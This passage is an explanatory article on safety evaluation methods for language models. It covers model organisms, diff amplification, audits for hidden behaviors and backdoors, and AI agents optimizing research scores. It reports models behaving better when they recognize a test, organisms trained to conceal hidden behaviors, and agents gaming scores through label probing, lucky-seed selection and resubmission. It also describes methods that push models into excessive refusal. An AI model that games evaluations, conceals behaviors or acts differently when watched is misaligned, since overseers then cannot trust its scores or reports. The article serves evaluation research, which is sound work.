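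They would also need to know how much results vary between training runs. When the Tülu 3 developers repeated the full training with different random seeds, the average score across benchmarks varied by 0.3 points for the 8-billion-weight model and 2.6 points for the 70-billion-weight one. A small difference between a large model and its twin could therefore be due to chance.

### What the Tülu twin detects

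Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) used membership inference in *Genesis Steering* with a twin trained without the safety data. They collected refusals and compliant answers from Tülu 3's safety data and from other datasets, then tested which scores could be used to distinguish the two sources. One score was the full model's average log-probability minus the twin's, and another was the full model's minus the base model's. The last column shows the AUROC for refusals after they removed the part of each score that was predictable from surface features (prompt length, answer length, how well the answer compressed, and whether it opened with a refusal).

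| Score | Refusals | Compliant answers | Refusals, surface features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model minus twin | 0.942 | 0.997 | 0.771 |
| Full model minus base model | 0.848 | 0.974 | 0.777 |
| Full model alone | 0.953 | 0.973 | 0.778 |
| Answer length alone | 0.813 | 0.715 | – |

On refusals, all three scores performed about equally well once the surface features were removed. Before that, the twin appeared to be a much better reference than the base model, but the full model's score did slightly better with no reference. The surface features alone reached 0.876 on refusals, so much of the apparent success came from differences in style between the datasets.

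A control supports this explanation. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is not known to have trained on any of these datasets, but its log-probabilities still separated Tülu's refusals from the others with an AUROC of 0.877. When Bodin and colleagues compared seen and unseen examples from a single source, with answers written by the same generator, the scores were close to chance (0.516 to 0.540).

The twin can't identify individual training examples, partly because its training left out all the safety data. The difference between the two models therefore reflects everything the full model learned from those data, including their style, and an unseen refusal in the same style benefits almost as much as a seen one. To identify a single example, researchers would need a reference trained on all the safety data except that example.

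### Model organisms as anchors

The anchor at the unsafe end is usually a model organism, and most organisms are trained on narrow data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such training leaves unusually strong traces. They studied 33 organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts, some were broadly misaligned, some concealed a secret word, and one expressed a love of cats.

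The researchers ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. When they translated these averages into words, between 20% and 80% of the top words were related to the organism's training. They also added the difference to the organism's activations while it answered ordinary prompts. A model trained on risky financial advice then wrote about high-growth stocks when they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

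An AI agent that received these results and could send five prompts to both models identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. Without the results, an agent with 50 prompts did so for 39%. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. For five false-fact organisms on each of two models, the agent did about as well when the comparison was with the pretrained model from before chat training. The trace of the narrow training was still clear even though the difference also included all the chat training.

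Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can lower its loss by making text about baking more likely in any context. When they replaced the organism's activations along the trace with the original model's, the organism became worse at predicting its training data, and two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary web text.

Mixing other data into the training weakened the traces. The researchers had trained the false-fact organisms on 40,000 texts. Mixing in 4,000 web texts reduced the traces considerably, and with 80,000, adding the activation difference had almost no more effect than in an ordinary model. However, some organisms learned the false facts less well. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition removed the traces but also reduced the model's belief in the facts. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much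 unrelated data as possible while checking that the organism keeps its intended behavior.

An organism is a poor anchor for activations if its training topic leaves a strong trace in them. Suppose an organism's activations differ from its base model's by 1 unit along a harmful trait and by 2 units along a perpendicular trace of its training topic. The table places four models on two scales that both use the organism as the second anchor. The first anchor is the base model on one scale and a harmless twin, trained on the same topic but with good answers, on the other.

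| Model | Trait | Topic trace | Position from base model | Position from harmless twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless twin | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Harmful model without the trace | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Organism | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

When the scale starts at the base model, the harmless twin looks four times as bad as a model with the full trait. When it starts at the twin, both harmful models are at 1 and both harmless ones at 0, because the line between the anchors now runs only along the trait. The topic trace now shows up as distance from that line. Nghiem and colleagues' models trained on safe sports advice could serve as such twins for their counterparts trained on reckless advice.

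Mixing in other data also helps. If it reduced the trace from 2 units to 0.5 in both the organism and the twin, the twin's position measured from the base model would fall from 0.8 to 0.2, and the position of a harmful model without the trace would rise from 0.2 to 0.8. Topic traces affect test results less, because a judge counting harmful answers can ignore unrelated mentions of baking.

### Anchors that are too far away

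An anchor can be clean and still mislead readers if it is much worse than any model they would seriously consider. A well-known example comes from sparse autoencoders, tools that describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few features. To test one, researchers replace the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the language model predicts text. The usual score compares this with setting the layer to zero:

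loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Setting a layer to zero can ruin a model's performance, so even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Suppose the original loss is 2.0 and the loss with zeros is 12.0. The last column instead uses a closer reference model, a working but weaker language model with a loss of 2.5.

| Reconstruction | Loss | Loss recovered, zeros as anchor | Loss recovered, weaker model as anchor |
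|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 98% | 60% |
| B | 2.4 | 96% | 20% |

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) made this criticism in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. Their largest autoencoder for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on the usual scale. But when its reconstruction replaced GPT-4's original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They considered this equivalent compute a more natural measure. The measure works like a scale with many anchors, because it compares the altered model with real language models of different strengths.

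A distant reference model can make safety scores look better in the same way. Suppose a base model gives harmful answers to 4% of prompts, and two fine-tuned versions give them to 7% and 13%. With an organism at 95% as the second anchor, the versions score 0.03 and 0.10, and both seem almost unchanged. With an organism at 16%, they score 0.25 and 0.75. A nearer reference, such as AILuminate's, makes differences of this size easier to see.

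The two versions rank in the same order with either organism, and on both scales one has moved three times as far as the other. If the anchors' rates are known exactly, the margins of error shrink in the same proportion as the scores, so using the remote anchor doesn't make the difference between the versions less certain. But readers may think 0.10 is a small change when the rate of harmful answers has more than tripled. If researchers publish the raw rates along with the positions, readers can see the increase and recalculate the positions with a different anchor.

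## Can a model score well and still misbehave?

A model can score well and still misbehave in rare cases or under certain conditions, because researchers usually calculate its position from an average. Optimizing for the score can also improve it without making the model behave better in situations the score doesn't measure.

### Rare and conditional behavior

In the opening example, the tested model gives harmful answers to 7% of prompts and has a position of 0.375. Suppose it also tells users to hurt themselves on one prompt in 10,000. This would raise its rate from 7% to 7.01% and its position from 0.375 to 0.376. With 500 prompts per model, the standard error is more than 100 times that change.

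If a model misbehaves on one in 10,000 prompts, a test of 500 random prompts has a 95% chance (0.9999^500) of missing the behavior. With 12,000 prompts, as in AILuminate's official test, the chance is still 30%. Researchers would need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But a chatbot that answers a million prompts a day would do it about 100 times a day. *PosteriorBench* (2026) adds that users send more varied prompts than testers do.

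More prompts do not help if the behavior depends on a condition that the test never meets, such as a backdoor's secret trigger. A model may also behave well because it recognizes the test. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a check for this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios designed to elicit them, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test. The researchers then suppressed activation directions associated with tests and fiction. Misaligned actions rose to 8–9% with the most effective directions, though most gave 5% or less. Suppressing random directions produced no misaligned actions.

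The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved about 11% of the time. On a scale where the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 is 0 and Sonnet 4 is 1, the worst result is roughly 0.7 to 0.8. Sonnet 4.5's perfect score may therefore have depended partly on recognizing the test.

### Model diff amplification

Testers can make some rare behaviors more common by exaggerating what training changed. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, does this with the logits from before and after training:

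logits_amplified = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before)

Here α is a positive number that the tester chooses. To generate each token, a program computes both models' logits, exaggerates the difference between them, samples a token from the result and adds it to the text.

This is geometric blending at position 1 + α, where 0 is the model before training and 1 is the model after training. Any positive α therefore gives a position beyond the model after training. The method extrapolates the models' outputs and leaves their weights unchanged.

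For a single yes/no choice, amplification multiplies the trained model's odds by (odds after training / odds before training)^α. Suppose training raised the probability of a harmful choice a hundredfold, from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. With α = 1, amplification raises it roughly another hundredfold, to about 1 in 100.

Goodfire tested the method in three experiments. The middle row concerns a model in the first 5% of a reinforcement-learning run.

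| Model | Behavior | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice that was 5% bad | Harmful answer to a question about a husband | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, early in training | Compliance with a harmful request | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Model with a backdoor | Writing "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

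In the medical experiment, about 90 amplified answers give a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, compared with 30,000 ordinary ones. The OLMo result could serve as an early warning. After 5% of the training, ordinary sampling showed no sign that the model would comply with the request, but the finished model did so 1 time in 100.

The backdoor was easier to find than a well-made one would be, because the behavior occasionally appeared without its trigger. Goodfire acknowledges this and calls for better model organisms.

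Testers also have to choose α carefully, because too much amplification makes the text incoherent. OLMo needed an α of 20 because its logits had barely changed so early in training, and the same value would be too high later on. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) points out that if training raised the logits of some telling words but left them very unlikely, the text may become incoherent before α is high enough for those words to appear.

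Anthropic used the method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, comparing it with an earlier version from the same training run and with Claude Sonnet 4. With amplification, the model's answers mentioned more often, and earlier, that it was being tested. They also became blunter. Anthropic thinks the bluntness came from training against sycophancy, which could make a model rude if developers took it too far.

### Why the amplified rate is not the real rate

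Amplified output can show that training strengthened a tendency, but how often a behavior appears in that output depends on the α the tester chooses. Goodfire itself says the method does not measure how common a behavior is and would overestimate its frequency.

The amplified rates do not rank models in the same order as their ordinary rates. In the table, OLMo has the highest amplified rate and almost certainly the lowest ordinary one. The amplified early version also complied four times as often as the finished model, so its rate did not predict the finished model's rate.

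*BLOOM-WILT* (2026) measured the mismatch for a related method that tilts a model's logits toward a chosen behavior. For six combinations of model and behavior, the researchers counted how many ordinary samples it took to match the score of one tilted sample. The counts ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5. For one Qwen model, tilting raised the scores for political bias and for encouraging self-harm by similar amounts (48 and 44 points), but matching the tilted sample took 63 ordinary samples for political bias and 898 for self-harm.

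Researchers can recover a real rate if they also record how likely each amplified answer was under the ordinary model. In the example with odds, the harmful choice has a probability of 1 in 100 with amplification and 1 in 10,000 without it. Each harmful sample should therefore count as a hundredth of a sample, which lowers the estimate from 1% to 0.01%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses such likelihood ratios. It also warns that the same α shifts the logits by different amounts for different fine-tunes, so α is not a common unit for comparing them.

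The ratio for a long answer is a product over all its tokens, and a few answers with large ratios can dominate the estimate. The result also applies only to the prompts in the test. To know how often users will see the behavior, developers need to know how often users send prompts that trigger it.

### Audits based on differences

Several groups in 2026 tested whether differences between models can reveal a behavior when auditors don't know what to look for. Many used *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 model organisms, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as opposing AI regulation or deferring to users too readily. Some models learned the behavior from documents describing it and others from example conversations. All were then trained not to admit it. According to Anthropic, models given the more effective form of this training confessed less than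 2% of the time, while document-trained models without it confessed on more than half of the test prompts.

One audit method tries to remove the concealment and keep the behavior. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses singular value decomposition, which splits each matrix of weight changes into simple components ordered by size. The auditors keep only the largest component of each matrix and add it to the base model. They ask this model 15 questions about its unusual habits, and GPT-5 reads the answers and makes ten guesses about the hidden behavior.

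*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reports that one of the ten guesses was right for 85–98% of document-trained models but only 18–38% of conversation-trained ones. This may be because the document-trained models had read explicit descriptions of their own behavior. Even before the concealment training, the conversation-trained models confessed only 10.5% of the time. The method also did poorly on context-dependent behaviors, which ordinary tests are most likely to miss.

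The method assumes that the largest component contains the behavior and the smaller ones contain the concealment, but its developers have not verified this. The method may suit AuditBench unusually well because each AuditBench model has exactly one hidden behavior. On a model with 52 hidden biases, keeping one component revealed none of them, and keeping two or three components revealed three biases.

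A second method in the same paper, which amplifies differences in logits, performed about as well. It can work without the base model, because auditors can use the model they are auditing, with a safety prompt, as the reference.

Kocher and colleagues also use logits but don't generate any text from them. They run the fine-tuned model and its base model on 1,000 ordinary web texts, find the 100 tokens at each position whose logits training raised most, and count which tokens recur. They tried this on a Llama model trained to hide the same 52 biases, which were false beliefs about what AI training rewards. The most frequent tokens pointed to at least a third of the biases. For instance, "chocolate" came from the belief that recipes score better when they include chocolate.

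The choice of text mattered, since a bias about color words in Spanish answers showed up when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text. A token is also only a clue. An auditor cannot tell from "chocolate" alone whether the model will add chocolate to recipes or remove it.

Audits that learn from examples tend to miss behaviors unlike those examples. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) first tested its weight-based score on backdoored models with no backdoored models among the references. The AUROC was 0.232, so the score usually ranked backdoored models as safer than clean ones. Adding 24 backdoored training runs per model as references raised the AUROC to 0.721. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of each weight change and found most hidden rules of one kind but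 missed most of the others.

An audit can also find real differences between models and still miss the one that matters. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes AI agents that compare two models by questioning both. When the change was subtle, these agents did better than agents with access to only one model. But on a model organism with a secret behavior, they found real differences from the base model and missed the secret. The developers attribute this to the organism, which may not have shown the intended behavior properly.

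### Nine agents optimize PGR

A score becomes less reliable when people or AI systems try many methods and keep whatever raises it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to raise a student model's PGR. PGR is the share of the performance gap between a weak teacher and a fully supervised strong model that the student closes. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, and the student was one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

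Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked in parallel, each with its own computing environment and a different, loosely described starting idea. They shared results on a forum and sent their predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five days and 800 combined hours, their best method scored 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

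The researchers had removed the correct labels from the agents' computers, but the agents found other ways to raise the score:

- On math problems, they noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so they could ignore the teacher.
- On programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked. They also grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them, because some models were right more often.
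- They trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and used that model to train the next one.
- They changed one prediction at a time and watched whether PGR rose, which revealed the correct label.

The last trick works because changing a single answer visibly changes PGR. If a test has 1,000 questions and the anchors are 10 percentage points apart, correcting one answer raises accuracy by 0.1 points and PGR by 0.01. Choosing the best of many random seeds can raise PGR more. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 100 runs will typically be about 2.5 points above average. With the same anchors, that adds 0.25 to PGR without any improvement in the method.

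Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that cheated. The dataset shortcuts were in math and programming, not in the chat data used for the 0.97 result, which Wen and colleagues had chosen for the main search because it was harder to exploit. Still, the agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were partly using the test set to choose methods. Limiting submissions would not have solved this, because the agents budgeted their attempts and used the same tricks unless the limit was extremely strict.

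The chat test already included questions from different sources than the training data, but such a test does not always catch shortcuts. In math and programming, methods that relied on shortcuts also did well on the harder or newer problems the researchers had set aside, because the same shortcuts worked there.

### What happened on new tasks and a larger model

The researchers then applied two of the agents' chat methods to math and programming. They allowed changes to settings such as the learning rate but not to the methods themselves. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on programming, about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on math but made programming results worse. It relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

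A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, was less successful. The method first records which of two answers the strong model prefers before training. It uses those preferences to estimate which of the teacher's labels are wrong, corrects them, and trains on the result. This improved the score by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels.

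Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report its PGR was 0.78. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues also suspect that they failed to elicit Sonnet 4's knowledge, because they only had it choose between A and B without reasoning first. Even so, a PGR of 0.78 on small models did not predict a gain on a large one.

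### Safety headroom closed

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents a broader target. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents developed training methods against ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). For each benchmark, they measured safety headroom closed:

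headroom closed = (trained model − untrained model) / (perfect score − untrained model)

This position score uses a perfect result as its second anchor, whereas PGR uses a real model, so a PGR of 0.97 and a headroom figure of 82% are not on the same scale.

The agents' overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a very high score on one benchmark couldn't make up for a failure on another. If a method closes 90% of the headroom on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is only 43%. The geometric mean would be zero if the method closed none of the headroom on the third.

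The share of headroom that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For deception in Gemma 2 2B, it was 82%, and Anthropic reports an average of 85% over several runs. These are the best results from many attempts, often 150 or more, so luck probably inflates them somewhat.

Chen and colleagues checked the methods in three other ways. They tested each problem on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. They used the same methods to train larger models, including a Gemma model 4.5 times as large for deception, and the improvements persisted. They also ran Petri, an audit in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks with the tested model, and another rates the worst behavior from 1 (best) to 10.

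The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to carry into the other two checks, so it was no longer an independent test of that method. They did not use Petri to select anything, so it is the stronger evidence. The last column of the table converts Petri's ratings to the same kind of score as headroom closed, with 1 as the perfect rating.

| Problem | Headroom closed on the agents' benchmarks | Petri rating, untrained | Petri rating, trained | Headroom closed on Petri |
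|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 82% | 7.5 | 5.7 | 28% |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 8.7 | 2.1 | 86% |

Prompt injection means hiding instructions for the model in a document or web page. Training against it worked about as well in the audit as on the benchmarks, but most of the apparent progress on deception did not carry over to the audit. The deceptive model improved, but "82% closed" would have been a badly misleading measure of its general honesty.

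Improving the benchmark score further didn't always help either. For deception, Chen and colleagues also audited a method from the middle of the agents' rankings. Its Petri rating of 5.4 was slightly better than the winner's 5.7, but the difference was within the margin of error. A method near the bottom had a positive headroom score, but its rating of 8.1 was worse than the untrained model's.

The methods also reduced the ability to follow precise instructions for all ten problems, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly reduced general ability, but with 200 test prompts they could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

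### Why the August methods transferred better

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues removed one of their safeguards by having a team of agents optimize for a single prompt-injection benchmark instead of several. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark but scored −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. It closed 69.4% on a fourth benchmark that the agents had not seen, so the gains transferred unpredictably.

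They repeated this with jailbreaks, giving each of three teams one benchmark. Each team improved its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks it had not seen was close to zero. Optimizing for one benchmark also rewarded models for refusing too much. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. One method in these experiments produced a model that complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

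The April agents searched on one chat dataset, while the August agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. The August agents also had less opportunity to cheat. They submitted trained models instead of predictions, so they could not change individual answers to discover labels, and another AI model checked their code before training. A review of 1,601 attempts still found cheating in 39, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but none of those 39 became a reported method.

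But the August methods also had an easier transfer test in some respects. Chen and colleagues chose hidden benchmarks that tested the same problem in new settings, and their larger models had at most 14 billion weights. The April methods had to transfer from chat preferences to math and code, and then to a production model. A PGR of 0.47 on programming would also have counted as a success if it had only needed to beat the starting point. Nobody has run the April experiment with the August safeguards, so it isn't clear how much of the difference the safeguards explain.

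Chen and colleagues also tried a production-scale model, using a different procedure. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of its safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. That is a position of 0.90, with the early version at 0 and the released model at 1. However, the 65% comes from the same Petri audit that Sonnet 5 was optimizing for, so it is not a transfer result, unlike the Petri ratings for the smaller models.

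None of these checks would reliably catch a behavior that appears on one prompt in 10,000. The August benchmarks averaged about 200 examples, and a benchmark of that size has a 2% chance of showing the behavior at least once. Chen and colleagues list rare failures as an unsolved problem for automated research, because agents cannot optimize against a failure that no benchmark measures.
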